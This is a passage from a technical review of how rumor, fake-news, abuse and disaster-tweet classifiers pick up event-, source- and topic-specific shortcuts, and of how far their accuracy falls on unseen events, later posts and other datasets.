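Event-based collection has the same effect as an r of 1, even though nobody discards posts for having the wrong label. The keyword search collects posts about one story involving Paul Walker, with one verdict, and posts that attach his name to a false story never enter the dataset. Hiring more labelers can average out individual habits, but it would not remove the link between the name and the label, because that link comes from the choice of story.

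Eisenstein disputes this general claim, and Joshi and colleagues' analysis of the word "not" also counts against it. Removing the correlations is difficult in practice too. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data and too much throws away meaningful signal.

Event names are easier to judge than "amazing", whose meaning leans toward praise. Nothing about the name "Paul Walker" suggests that a story is true. A researcher can therefore use the z-statistic to find suspicious names without accepting that every correlation is spurious, but someone still has to separate the names from the words that are relevant to the task.

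### Why 78 posts are not 78 observations

The z-statistic assumes that the occurrences of a word are independent, but the labels of the 78 posts all depended on whether the actor had died. If the report of the death had been a hoax, all 78 would have been false.

Statisticians face the same problem when they survey several people from one household, whose answers tend to be alike. They correct for it by calculating an effective sample size:

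n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between the labels of two posts about the same event. Event-level labeling makes ρ equal to 1, so the 78 posts count as one observation and z falls from 15.3 to 1.7. If a quarter of all stories are true, a single story has a one in four chance of being true, so the result is not surprising. Even a ρ of 0.1, which could easily occur with post-level labels, would make the 78 posts equivalent to only about nine independent observations.

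Both sample sizes are correct, for different questions. Cross-entropy counts every post separately, so all 78 push a classifier to rely on the actor's name during training. But together they provide only one observation about whether future stories about the actor will be true. An event word can therefore strongly influence training even though the dataset contains almost no evidence that its link with the label will last.

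### Labels tied to sources and dates

Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine posts from several earlier collections, partly to balance the classes, which created further links to the labels. In Twitter16, every post from one of these collections is true. Wu and Hooi found that those posts received an average of 308 comments and reposts over 185 hours. The averages for the other three collections range from 338 to 623 interactions and from 567 to 1,215 hours.

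To test how well these patterns predict the labels, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on only the number of interactions and the time they spanned. On events that were not in its training data, it was right 55.6 percent of the time for Twitter16 and 44.2 percent for Twitter15, where chance is about 25 percent. For PHEME, which comes from a single source, it was right only 26.9 percent of the time. Splitting the training and test data by event does not remove this kind of link because each source covers many events.

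Thibault and colleagues similarly used random forests to screen many misinformation datasets. They gave each forest only the 40 most frequent words in a dataset, after removing words such as "the", and trained it to distinguish true from false. They flagged six of the 26 datasets of short claims and six of the eight datasets of longer texts. The flagged datasets included Twitter15 and Twitter16, where the forests had macro F1 scores of 0.62 and 0.66, compared with 0.49 and 0.43 for random guessing.

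Forty words can identify only a few of the 298 events in Twitter15, so this test probably understates the problem there. A second test replaced the words with the first three digits of each post's Twitter ID, which encodes the time of posting. Those digits alone gave a macro F1 of 0.86 on Twitter15 and 0.96 on Twitter16. Posts about one event tend to appear close together, so a rough date can indicate the event even when the text contains no keywords. The earlier collections may also cover different periods, which would add to the effect.

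In TruthSeeker2023, a larger and more recent Twitter dataset, the words linked to labels include names that stay in the news for years. Of the 10,664 posts that mention "Biden", only 44 are true. None of the 2,584 posts with "Harris" is true, compared with 63 percent of the 9,880 with "Trump". Unlike many names in Twitter15, which may never come up again, these names would keep appearing in new stories, where they could mislead a classifier that had learned the links.

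Some of the strongest cues are ordinary words rather than names. In the news dataset IFND, the word "fact" occurs in 9,367 false items and 17 true ones, probably because many of the false items came from fact-check headlines.

### Topics in abuse datasets

Abuse is rare in a random sample of posts. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1 and 3 percent of tweets are abusive. Researchers therefore look for abuse where they expect to find it, and their search terms largely determine the dataset's topics.

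Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by their pointwise mutual information with abuse in two Twitter datasets. The Founta dataset is close to a random sample, and its top ten words are insults, swear words and slurs. The Waseem dataset came from searches for 17 terms that its creators expected to turn up abuse, and its top four words are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Many of its tweets discuss whether women are suited to commentating on football, a subject that attracted sexist remarks. The search terms are also linked to labels, since "WomenAgainstFeminism" tends to appear in abusive tweets and "gamergate" in harmless ones.

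This topic bias is partly an event bias. According to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), most tweets labeled "sexist" in the Waseem dataset relate to debates over one Australian television show. The show's name is not among the top ten words by PMI, perhaps because many harmless tweets also mention it. PMI gives higher scores to words that occur almost exclusively with one label, so the top ten may not show what most of the posts are about.

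The tweets also come from very few people. Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts wrote more than 70 percent of the sexist tweets and one account wrote 1,915, or 99 percent, of the racist tweets. Like the posts about Paul Walker, these tweets are far from independent observations. Any expression that the main author of the racist tweets liked to use would have a very high z-statistic for racism.

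Slurs and swear words are relevant to abuse in a way that "football" is not, but their link to the label also depends on how researchers collected the posts. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, counted such words in three datasets. In the Founta dataset, 83 percent of the posts that contain one are abusive or offensive, compared with 8 percent of the posts that don't. In the Davidson dataset, 96 percent of the normal posts also contain one, so its presence is little help in predicting the label. Such differences are one reason classifiers often do much worse on abuse datasets they weren't trained on, a pattern that Yin and Zubiaga (2021) review in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*.

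Single-word counts can miss a topic that people discuss in many different words. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, used topic modeling, which groups words that tend to occur in the same texts and needs no labels. They applied it to about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, roughly 10 percent of them toxic. They identified 20 topics and assigned each comment to its most probable topic.

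They then read the leading words of each topic and sorted the topics by hand. Eleven topics concern the running of Wikipedia, with leading words such as "edit", "article" and "copyright". These topics account for 54 percent of all comments but only 18 percent of the toxic ones. About 3 percent of the comments on these topics are toxic, compared with about 17 percent of the rest. Words about editing are therefore associated with harmless comments in this dataset, but they would be of little use on Twitter. Only 21 percent of the normal tweets in the Founta dataset fall under the Wikipedia topics, compared with 58 percent of the normal Wikipedia comments.

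Nearly half of the toxic comments belong to two of the 20 topics, and the leading words of those two are as general as "know", "think" and "time", so topic modeling reveals little about what these comments discuss. The method can still help before labeling begins, when Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko suggest inspecting the topics and keeping only a sample of messages from any overrepresented topic, such as an incident involving a celebrity.

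### Names whose link to the label reversed

A link is spurious only if it fails in the situations where people will use the model, and counts from a single period cannot show whether it does. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) took ten names and calculated what share of the news posts mentioning each one on the Chinese platform Weibo was fake in each of two periods. The table gives seven of the names and the totals for the dataset.

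| Name | Fake, 2010–2017 | Fake, 2018 | Posts, 2010–2017 | Posts, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 51% | 32% | 543 | 197 |
| Hong Kong | 73% | 27% | 212 | 59 |
| Nanjing | 69% | 8% | 158 | 51 |
| Apple | 62% | 74% | 66 | 86 |
| Donald Trump | 3% | 67% | 29 | 144 |
| McDonald | 54% | 100% | 24 | 53 |
| Lionel Messi | 0% | 89% | 8 | 95 |
| All posts | 25% | 20% | 10,221 | 6,128 |

The PMI between Trump's name and the label "fake" rose from about −2.9 bits in the first period to +1.7 bits in the second. A classifier that had learned to treat the name as a sign of real news would have been wrong about two thirds of the posts that mentioned Trump in 2018. For Apple, the link strengthened in the same direction, so a classifier that relied on it would have benefited.

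Some of these figures rest on very little data. Only eight posts mentioned Messi before 2018. If each had a 25 percent chance of being fake, all eight would be real about one time in ten, even if the posts were independent. The 53 fake posts about McDonald in 2018 may repeat a single rumor. The changes for Hong Kong and Nanjing are harder to dismiss because they involve more posts. Zhu and colleagues chose the ten names as typical examples, so the table shows that links can reverse within a year or so, but not how often they do.

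### What a trained classifier does with the links

Counts cannot show which of these links a trained classifier uses. When dozens of posts repeat one headline, every word in it has almost the same association with the label, and a classifier could rely on any of them or on none. Wu and Hooi measured a large fall in accuracy on unseen events, which suggests that rumor detectors rely on something specific to events but doesn't identify the words. Strong links can also go unused. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found a word pattern that made one label's odds ten times higher in a dataset of sentence pairs but had no detectable influence on either of the two classifiers they tested.

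## Rumor detectors tested on events they have not seen

The simplest way to find out whether a rumor detector depends on familiar events is to train and test it twice on the same posts, once with an event-mixed split and once with an event-separated split. The model, labels and ratio of training to test posts stay the same. If the detector has learned signs of rumor common to all events, it should score about equally well both times.

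### The same posts divided two ways

Researchers using PHEME have long kept its events separate between training and testing. *All-in-one* (2018) trained detectors on all the events but one, tested them on the remaining event, and repeated this for each event, a procedure called leave-one-event-out testing. Researchers using Twitter15 and Twitter16 usually divided the data at random.

In *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions*, Khoo and colleagues (2020) tested models that read a post together with its replies, using both random splits and splits by event. With random splits, their best models were 85.2 percent accurate on Twitter15 and 87.4 percent on Twitter16. On PHEME, the models sorted rumors from events absent from the training data into true, false and unverified. The best macro F1 was only 0.395, when guessing would give about 0.33. Khoo and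 colleagues suspected that splitting by event caused the low score. When they split PHEME at random instead, the same model scored 0.774.

Wu and Hooi made the comparison systematically, with eight models and all three datasets. Four of the models were fine-tuned language models, including BERT. The other four also used information about how a post spread, such as who replied to whom. Wu and Hooi used the event identifiers released with each dataset to make the event-separated splits. The table gives the range of accuracy across the eight models, with each model's accuracy averaged over 20 runs. Chance accuracy is about 25 percent in every case.

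| Dataset | Events mixed | Events separated |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| PHEME | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

In every dataset, the worst model on familiar events scored at least 15 points higher than the best model did on new events. BiGCN, a neural network that follows the tree of replies up and down, was always the best model on new events. The language model XLNet was only 28.8 percent accurate on new events in Twitter16, with a macro F1 of 0.21.

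The 20 runs appear to have used the same split of events. If so, averaging them reduces the variation due to randomness in training, but not the variation due to which events were chosen for the test set. The choice of test events matters most for PHEME, where five events supply nearly all the posts.

Sophisticated models also lost their advantage on new events. Wu and Hooi built a simple classifier that averages the word counts of a post and its replies and feeds the averages to a small neural network. On new events in Twitter15, it was 48.7 percent accurate, better than all eight established models. A version that used only the post was 33.8 percent accurate on Twitter15 and 42.8 percent accurate on PHEME, where it scored just below BiGCN.

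Some of the accuracy that remains on new events may come from source cues, the links between the labels and the earlier collections that make up Twitter15 and Twitter16. The random forest described earlier, which used only the number and timing of interactions with a post, was more accurate than all eight models on new events in both datasets. On Twitter16 it was 55.6 percent accurate, 11 points ahead of BiGCN. The number of interactions alone gave about 43 percent accuracy on either dataset.

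A model that uses the tree of replies could pick up some of the same information, so even BiGCN's 44.3 percent may overstate how well it would do on posts gathered differently. This doubt does not apply to PHEME, where the forest did little better than chance.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

A chronological split comes closer to actual use, because a working detector has to judge rumors that appear after it was trained. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, compared random and chronological splits on Twitter15, Twitter16, PHEME and a set of 4,664 Weibo posts, reducing each dataset to two classes. For the chronological split, they trained the model on the earliest 70 percent of posts, tuned it on the next 10 percent, and tested it on the latest 20 percent.

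In Twitter16 and Weibo, the two classes come from periods that do not overlap, so the latest fifth of the posts would all have had the same label. Mu and colleagues therefore also ordered the posts within each class and took the latest fifth of each. The table gives BERT's macro F1 on this version of the split, and chance is 0.50.

| Dataset | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
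| Twitter16 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| PHEME | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Weibo | 0.91 | 0.88 |

On the two datasets with event-level labels, BERT fell to about the level of guessing. Logistic regression on counts of words and short phrases fell just as far, from 0.89 to 0.49 on Twitter16, so the failure is not limited to large neural networks. Mu and colleagues also ran leave-one-event-out tests on PHEME, where BERT scored 0.71, close to its chronological score. This is consistent with new events, rather than the passage of time itself, causing most of the fall.

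A second study, *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2023), added detectors that use replies, user profiles or images. It also added a backward split, which trains on the newest posts and tests on the oldest. Nobody would use a detector this way, but the comparison helps show whether later posts are simply harder to classify.

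They also measured how similar the training and test posts were by dividing the number of distinct words the two sets share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The table gives this overlap beside the accuracy of BERT, which received only the post as input. Twitter15 and Twitter16 have four classes here, and the other datasets have two. Weibo16 is the Weibo collection from the earlier study, Weibo20 is a newer one, and Sun-MM is a set of tweets with images.

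| Dataset | Accuracy: random | Forward | Backward | Overlap: random | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 61.5% | 36.6% | 36.7% | 19.6% | 11.2% | 11.7% |
| Twitter16 | 59.8% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 17.1% | 9.9% | 10.6% |
| Weibo16 | 91.8% | 88.9% | 80.9% | 28.4% | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| Weibo20 | 92.0% | 73.8% | 89.8% | 26.2% | 20.9% | 21.8% |
| Sun-MM | 83.9% | 70.8% | 80.7% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 13.4% |

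Random splits gave the highest accuracy and the greatest vocabulary overlap in every dataset. Mu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between overlap and accuracy, but this figure overstates how well overlap explains the drop in accuracy. It pools two-class datasets with four-class ones, where accuracy is bound to be lower, and the four-class datasets also have the least overlap. Within Weibo20, the forward and backward splits have nearly the same overlap but differ in accuracy by 16 points, so something besides shared vocabulary must account for that difference.

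One experiment in this study removed the words of the posts from the input to a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, leaving only facts about the author, such as the number of followers. On Twitter15, this lowered accuracy from 73.9 to 38.3 percent with a random split, where training and test posts come from the same period. With a forward split, where the test posts come later, accuracy fell only from 41.3 to 37.5 percent. On Twitter16, accuracy on later posts was higher without the words (41.7 percent) than with them (37.3 percent).

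In the Weibo datasets, models that used replies kept their accuracy much better than models that used posts. A model that used only the replies was 93.8 percent accurate on later posts in Weibo16, compared with 92.9 percent on a random split. Replies to false rumors often contained words such as "false", "really?" and "truth", which are not specific to any one event. Replies are less useful for catching a rumor early, since people have to write them first.

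Detectors may also score well on Weibo16 by recognizing the kind of account that posted. Given only facts about the author, the support vector machine was 93.6 percent accurate on later posts. The non-rumors in this dataset come from mainstream media accounts, which presumably have many followers and verified status. A detector that learned to recognize such accounts could continue to do well as events change, but fail on a false report from a large news outlet or a true one from an ordinary person.

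Images can also carry event cues. In Sun-MM, rumors about one plane crash came with similar pictures, and the macro F1 of an image-only model fell from 0.68 with a random split to 0.51 on later posts.

### Moving to another dataset

*True or False* (Ni, Li and Kao, 2021) fine-tuned BERT on each of five datasets and tested every classifier on all five. The datasets were Twitter15, Twitter16, PHEME, and headlines from GossipCop (celebrity news) and PolitiFact (political news). Each classifier had an F1 between 0.82 and 0.91 on test data from its own dataset. On the other datasets, F1 ranged from 0.24 to 0.61 and averaged 0.43.

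New events only partly explain the poor result on Twitter15. Ni and colleagues used the labels "true" and "false" for every dataset, but their counts for PHEME, 3,830 true and 1,972 false, are the counts of non-rumors and rumors. A rumor that journalists later confirmed therefore counts as false. The classifier trained on PHEME learned a different distinction from the one tested on Twitter15, and would have done poorly even on identical events. *Lifelong Evolution* (2025) repeats the relabeling. Its counts for the Ottawa shooting, 470 "fake" and 420 "real", are the counts of rumors and non-rumors.

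Ni and colleagues suggest that more training data improves transfer, because the classifiers trained on the two largest datasets did best, but their results support this only weakly. The GossipCop classifier, trained on headlines from a set of 22,140, averaged 0.48 on the other four datasets. The Twitter15 classifier, trained on posts from a set of only 742, had the same average, mainly because it scored 0.61 on the closely related Twitter16.

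Wu and Hooi provide a cleaner comparison, because they transferred only between Twitter15 and Twitter16, which have the same four labels, and removed any events that the training and test data shared. On Twitter16, the language model DistilBERT was 40.7 percent accurate after training on Twitter15 and 38.0 percent accurate after training on other Twitter16 events. On Twitter15, it was 41.7 percent accurate after training on Twitter16 and 38.1 percent accurate after training on other Twitter15 events. Changing the dataset therefore did not reduce DistilBERT's accuracy further when the events were already new. BiGCN also lost no accuracy when it moved from Twitter16 to Twitter15, but after training on Twitter15 it was only 36.8 percent accurate on Twitter16, compared with 44.3 percent after training on Twitter16 itself. Source cues may have helped in the cases where accuracy did not fall, because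 researchers collected the two datasets in similar ways.

In another test, Ni and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of simple statements, one false and one true, such as "Human blood is generally blue" and the same sentence with "red". They kept only statements that nearly all of ten volunteers judged correctly. All five classifiers were between 48 and 52 percent accurate. The one trained on Twitter16 labeled almost every statement false, while those trained on PHEME and GossipCop labeled almost every statement true.

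These statements are very different from breaking news, so we can infer little from the result about how the classifiers would perform on future rumors. But it does show that the classifiers had not learned to tell true statements from false ones in general.

### Newer tests, including one without a drop

Detectors that rely more on how users respond to an article than on its words seem to lose less performance on new events. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Fake News Detection*, tested four detectors that combine an article's text with information about user responses. One links two articles when the same users shared both. User information helps because users tend to share either mostly real or mostly fake news. When they allowed training only on articles and shares from before a cutoff date, F1 was up to 8.6 points lower than with the usual random split. Part of that drop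 arises because the usual procedure also lets detectors use shares that occur after training.

In one large test, a model performed no worse on an unfamiliar event. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, assembled 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, covering 2017 to 2022, and gave each article its publisher's reliability label. They trained a language model on articles unrelated to COVID-19 and tested it on articles about the pandemic. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guesses and 1 for perfect classification, was 0.43 on held-out articles unrelated to COVID-19 and 0.46 on the pandemic articles, even though the pandemic brought many new terms.

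The design of the data may explain this. Reliable and unreliable publishers both cover the major stories, so an event's name is a weak predictor of the label, and using it would do little to reduce training error. The articles also span thousands of events. Verhoeven and colleagues kept most of the language model's weights fixed, which limits how much the model can learn about particular names.

The same classifier did lose accuracy when tested on publishers or political leanings missing from its training data, both of which were tied to the labels. The coefficient fell from 0.48 to 0.37 on unfamiliar publishers, and from 0.56 to 0.19 when the classifier was trained on left-leaning and centrist publishers and tested on right-leaning ones. A classifier can thus generalize to new events and still rely on shortcuts, if the shortcuts in its training data concern something other than the event.

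Recent rumor detection papers differ in how they address unseen events. *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (2025) reports tests on three PHEME events withheld from training, the latest 300 posts from Twitter15 and Twitter16 combined, a second platform and a second dataset. *GCML* (2025) treats rumors on emerging topics as a problem that existing methods handle poorly.

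*LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) follows what it calls the standard benchmark setting on PHEME and Weibo instead of a strictly time-based one. *TRGCN* (2026) lists 1,490 events in Twitter15, but that is the number of posts. Anyone who treats each post as a separate event will see no need to keep posts about the same news event from appearing in both the training and test sets.

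### What the drop measures

Separating events removes copies of test posts from the training data, can change the class proportions, and reduces the variety of events available for training. These changes, as well as reliance on event keywords, could contribute to the gap between the two scores.

Near-duplicate posts explain little of BERT's high accuracy on random splits of Twitter15 and Twitter16. Mu and colleagues, in *It's about Time*, counted the test posts that differed from some training post by no more than about 20 characters, or two or three words. With a random split of Twitter15, 35 of the 149 test posts had such a near-duplicate, and BERT classified all 35 correctly. It also classified 102 of the other 114 correctly, so leaving out the near-duplicates lowers its accuracy only from 92 to 89 percent, while its accuracy with the chronological split was 57 percent. On Twitter16,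 leaving out the near-duplicates lowers accuracy from 94 to 93 percent.

This calculation removes the copies from the test score but not their influence on training. It also misses posts that tell the same story in somewhat different words. Still, BERT did nearly as well on posts with no close match in the training data, as long as they came from the same mix of stories, so it was not simply looking up memorized posts.

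Changed class proportions explain little of the drop on Twitter15. In the ordinary chronological split, one class made up 55 percent of the training posts and 35 percent of the test posts, and BERT's macro F1 was 0.529. When Mu and colleagues kept the two classes equal in both sets, BERT's score was 0.528. Logistic regression did worse with equal classes, falling from 0.56 to 0.41.

Class proportions may matter more for PHEME, where a single event can make up most of a test set. *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models* (2020) notes that the mix of true, false and unverified rumors varies greatly between events. The share of rumors varies too. When the Charlie Hebdo shooting is the test event in the five-event release, 41 percent of the training posts are rumors but only 22 percent of the test posts are. A classifier that applied the training rate to the new event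 would overestimate the odds of a rumor by a factor of about 2.4. Some of PHEME's small events are even more extreme because the whole event is one false or unverified rumor, as *All-in-one* points out.

The effect of having fewer training events is harder to isolate. A random split of Twitter15 puts posts from nearly every large event in the training set, while an event-separated split withholds some events entirely, so a detector might do worse simply because it has seen fewer kinds of story. Wu and Hooi did not run the natural control, which would be to reduce the event-mixed training set to the same number of events and still test on those same events.

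Comparisons between datasets give only indirect evidence about whether the number of training events matters. If it were decisive, performance on new events should drop much more for PHEME, which has nine events, than for Twitter15, which has 298. In Wu and Hooi's experiment, it dropped less for PHEME. Verhoeven and colleagues found no drop in their data, which has thousands of events. The variety of events could explain this, but the weak link between events and labels explains it equally well.

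Most of the drop in performance on Twitter15 and Twitter16 remains after these deductions. The experiment that removed the posts' text shows that the remaining drop comes from the wording, since the text helped much more on a random split than on later posts. Event keywords are the obvious candidates, but a shared headline contains verbs and adjectives as well as names, and these splits can't show which words a detector used.

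### The clue from PHEME

On new events, the best model's accuracy fell by about 46 points on Twitter15 and Twitter16, which have event-level labels, but by only 26 points on PHEME, where journalists judged posts one by one. Wu and Hooi take this as a sign that event-level labeling worsens the failure on new events. The best scores on new events were almost the same in all three datasets, between 42.8 and 44.3 percent, so the difference comes almost entirely from the scores on familiar events. Knowing the event helped less on PHEME, as one would expect if the event reveals less about the label there.

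The datasets differ in more than their labels. According to *An Analytical Emotion Framework of Rumour Threads on Social Media* (2025), the researchers behind Twitter15 took stories from Snopes and adjusted the search keywords for each one until the results were precise. For PHEME, researchers followed breaking news and picked out the rumors afterward. Posts about one Twitter15 event are therefore likely to be more alike than posts about one PHEME event, regardless of how they are labeled. Twitter15 also has the source cues that PHEME lacks.

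The size of the drop varied widely in other experiments on PHEME. The last column of the table gives the share of the advantage over chance that remained on new events. For example, the best accuracy on Twitter15 was 64 points above chance on familiar events and 18 points above chance on new ones, so 28 percent of the advantage remained.

| Dataset and labels | Source | Measure | Familiar events | New events | Chance | Advantage kept |
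|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15, four classes | Wu and Hooi | Accuracy | 89.2% | 42.8% | 25% | 28% |
| Twitter16, four classes | Wu and Hooi | Accuracy | 90.2% | 44.3% | 25% | 30% |
| PHEME, four classes | Wu and Hooi | Accuracy | 69.2% | 43.4% | 25% | 42% |
| PHEME, rumor or not | Mu and colleagues | Macro F1 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 59% |
| PHEME, true, false or unverified | Khoo and colleagues | Macro F1 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 14% |

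The percentages are only roughly comparable because the models and measures differ, but the contrast between the last two rows is large. Detectors kept more than half of their advantage when deciding whether a post was a rumor, and almost none of it when deciding whether a rumor was true.

One explanation is that conversations about the same rumor would normally receive the same truth label, even if journalists judged each post separately. A PHEME event contains many rumors, and one rumor can start several conversations. For truth labels, each rumor then acts like a small event with event-level labeling. In one example from Khoo and colleagues, a post labeled "false" claims that Canadian authorities had given the United States the name of a suspect in the Ottawa shooting. If several posts repeat this claim, the suspect's name could become a shortcut within the event.

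The scores on familiar events also suggest that classifiers use cues more specific than the event itself. A classifier given only the event of each PHEME post could reach a macro F1 of about 0.60 on the rumor task, but BERT reached 0.85. The difference must come from genuine cues or from words tied to particular stories within an event. An event-separated split keeps the test events and their stories out of the training data, and BERT's score of 0.71 on new events suggests that it had learned both kinds of cue.

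The clue supports the view that shared labels create shortcuts, but "post-level labeling" only partly describes PHEME. The important factor is how many posts about one story have the same label, which depends on what the labels indicate.

### Whether the text holds an answer at all

These results do not prove that shortcuts are to blame. The text of a new claim may contain nothing that reveals whether the claim is true. In that case the detector had no genuine cue to learn in place of event words, and no change to its training could have helped.

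In a study by Thibault and colleagues, eight experts examined 1,230 claims from 29 misinformation datasets and judged whether each contained enough information to determine its truth. Every expert, and an AI system given the same task, found that at least half of the claims they examined could not be assessed without searching for evidence. On average, the experts judged more than a quarter of the claims in Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME too vague to check even with a search. Thibault and colleagues warn that comparing text-only detectors on such data may favor the best shortcut learner over the best detector.

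The support vector machine in the second study by Mu and colleagues still recognized non-rumors fairly well on a forward split of Twitter15, with an F1 of 0.59 compared with 0.73 on a random split. For true rumors, F1 fell from 0.80 on the random split to 0.09 on the forward split. A post's style can show whether it is ordinary news or an unconfirmed story, but true and false rumors may be worded identically.

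True rumors were an exception to this pattern on the backward split of the same dataset. BiGCN kept an F1 of 0.79 for them, while its F1 for unverified rumors fell to 0.12. Source cues may explain the high score for true rumors, because all the posts from one of the collections used to build Twitter16 are true, and the two datasets share several collections.

The objection is weaker for detectors that use more than the post itself. Replies raised the accuracy of Wu and Hooi's simple classifier on new events in Twitter15 from 33.8 to 48.7 percent, and their own method, which adds information about each publisher's other posts, raised it further. But on PHEME, adding replies lowered accuracy from 42.8 to 32.6 percent. A likely reason is that fewer of PHEME's replies openly call a claim true or false. Khoo and colleagues found that "fake" appeared in connection with 14.1 percent of the claims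 in Twitter15 but only 2.2 percent of those in PHEME, and "real" with 34.4 percent in Twitter15 and 11.7 percent in PHEME.

Outside evidence also helps. *PHEMEPlus* (2022) adds evidence retrieved from the web to PHEME's rumors. In leave-one-event-out tests, BERT and the related model RoBERTa generally did best when given both the rumor and the evidence. Each model had one exception, on an event where a single class dominated.

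The objection therefore holds for much of the task of judging whether a rumor is true when the post is the only input, and less for deciding whether a post is a rumor at all. It also limits what a low score on new events can prove, because a detector that is 34 percent accurate on them may have either neglected better evidence in the posts or learned all the evidence they contain. In the earlier calculation with two events and one genuine cue, a classifier that relied heavily on event names did exactly as well on a new event as one trained on the genuine cue alone.

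## Disaster and abuse classifiers tested on new events and topics

Rumor detectors may fail on new events because they learned shortcuts, or because the posts contain nothing that reveals whether a rumor is true. Disaster and abuse posts help separate these explanations. A reader can usually tell that "the bridge has collapsed" reports damage, or that an insult is abusive, without checking facts. If classifiers for these tasks also do much worse on new events, a lack of evidence in the posts is unlikely to be the main reason for their failure.

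### New events and new types of event

A disaster may be new to a classifier because it is a new event of a known type, such as an earthquake in Nepal for a classifier trained on earthquakes elsewhere, or because it is a new type, such as a flood for a classifier trained only on earthquakes. Names and places change in both cases, but a new type also changes much of the vocabulary, for instance from "rubble" to "sandbags". Leave-one-event-out testing measures performance on a new event of a known type, as long as the training data include another event of that type. To measure performance on a new type, researchers have to withhold every event of that type from training.

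Imran, Mitra and Srivastava (2016), in *Cross-Language Domain Adaptation for Classifying Crisis-Related Short Messages*, used tweets about five earthquakes and six floods, labeled with six types of information, such as damage, donations and sympathy. For each disaster, they set aside 30 percent of the tweets as a fixed test set and trained a random forest on tweets from all earlier disasters of the same type. They then added the other 70 percent to the training data and trained again. The table gives the F1 score for each.

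| Test disaster | Earlier disasters only | With tweets about the test disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica earthquake | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Guatemala earthquake | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Bohol earthquake | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Nepal earthquake | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Queensland floods | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Alberta floods | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Manila floods | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Colorado floods | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Sardinia floods | 0.54 | 0.88 |
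| Average | 0.54 | 0.84 |

Both columns use the same test tweets, so harder tweets cannot explain the lower scores on the left. However, the classifiers on the right had more training data. Imran and colleagues also do not describe removing retweets, so some test tweets may have had copies in the training set.

Language also explains part of the gap. About 90 percent of the tweets about the Italian earthquake were in Italian, and those from Costa Rica and Guatemala were largely in Spanish. A classifier that only counts words cannot use the Italian word for "damage" to recognize damage in an English tweet. The smallest drop, 0.07, was for Colorado, where the training data included two earlier floods in English-speaking countries. The next smallest was for Manila, where the training data included an earlier Philippine flood with the same mixture of English and Tagalog.

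The Nepal results do not fit this explanation. A classifier trained only on the Manila floods scored 0.25 on the Nepal tweets, while one trained on four earthquakes scored 0.15. Something particular to the Nepal data must have hurt performance, and one possible cause is the labeling. Volunteers labeled tweets about some of the disasters while they were happening, and paid workers labeled tweets about others.

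Training on more events did not always help. On the Alberta floods, a classifier trained on the Queensland floods alone scored 0.61, and adding the Philippine floods lowered this to 0.40. On the Colorado floods, the score rose from 0.48 with one earlier flood to 0.76 with four.

*Cross-Lingual Query-Based Summarization of Crisis-Related Social Media* (2022) compares how multilingual classifiers perform on a new language and on a new event. In one test, the classifiers were trained on messages about an event in several languages and tested on messages about the same event in another language. In the other, the training data contained no messages about the test event. The classifiers generally did worse in the second test, apparently because they had learned the places, damage and needs of particular disasters better than what disasters have in common.

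*Enhancing Crisis-Related Tweet Classification with Entity-Masked Language Modeling and Multi-Task Learning* (2022) reports that scores varied widely even among events of the same type. They were lowest for COVID-19 events, although the training data included three other COVID-19 events.

### When datasets define a label differently

Padhee, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering of Social Media Messages for Humanitarian Aid Response during Crisis*, trained RoBERTa to find informative tweets about Hurricane Dorian. The model was 87.7 percent accurate on other Dorian tweets. On an existing dataset from other disasters, its accuracy was 82.1 percent for floods in Sri Lanka, 59.9 percent for Hurricane Maria and 54.3 percent for Hurricane Harvey. If similarity between disasters determined accuracy, the model should have done better on Maria and Harvey, which were hurricanes like Dorian, than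 on the floods.

For the Dorian dataset, workers labeled a tweet informative only if it was about people asking for humanitarian help or about help on the way. The other dataset followed a different standard, and its labelers marked an advertisement for a blouse named "Irma" as informative. The Dorian classifier labeled the advertisement uninformative, which was correct under the Dorian definition but counted as an error.

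Event keywords are an unlikely cause of these low scores. All the training tweets came from a single event, so the name "Dorian" could do little to separate informative tweets from the rest. Padhee and colleagues also removed hashtags before training. Place names within the disaster area could still have become shortcuts, but the different definitions of "informative" are a more direct explanation. If many Harvey and Maria tweets were informative only in a broader sense, a classifier that applied the narrow definition perfectly would still score badly. Padhee and colleagues concluded that the labels needed adjustment. Measuring how much of the gap the labels caused would require relabeling a sample of the Harvey and Maria tweets using the Dorian instructions.

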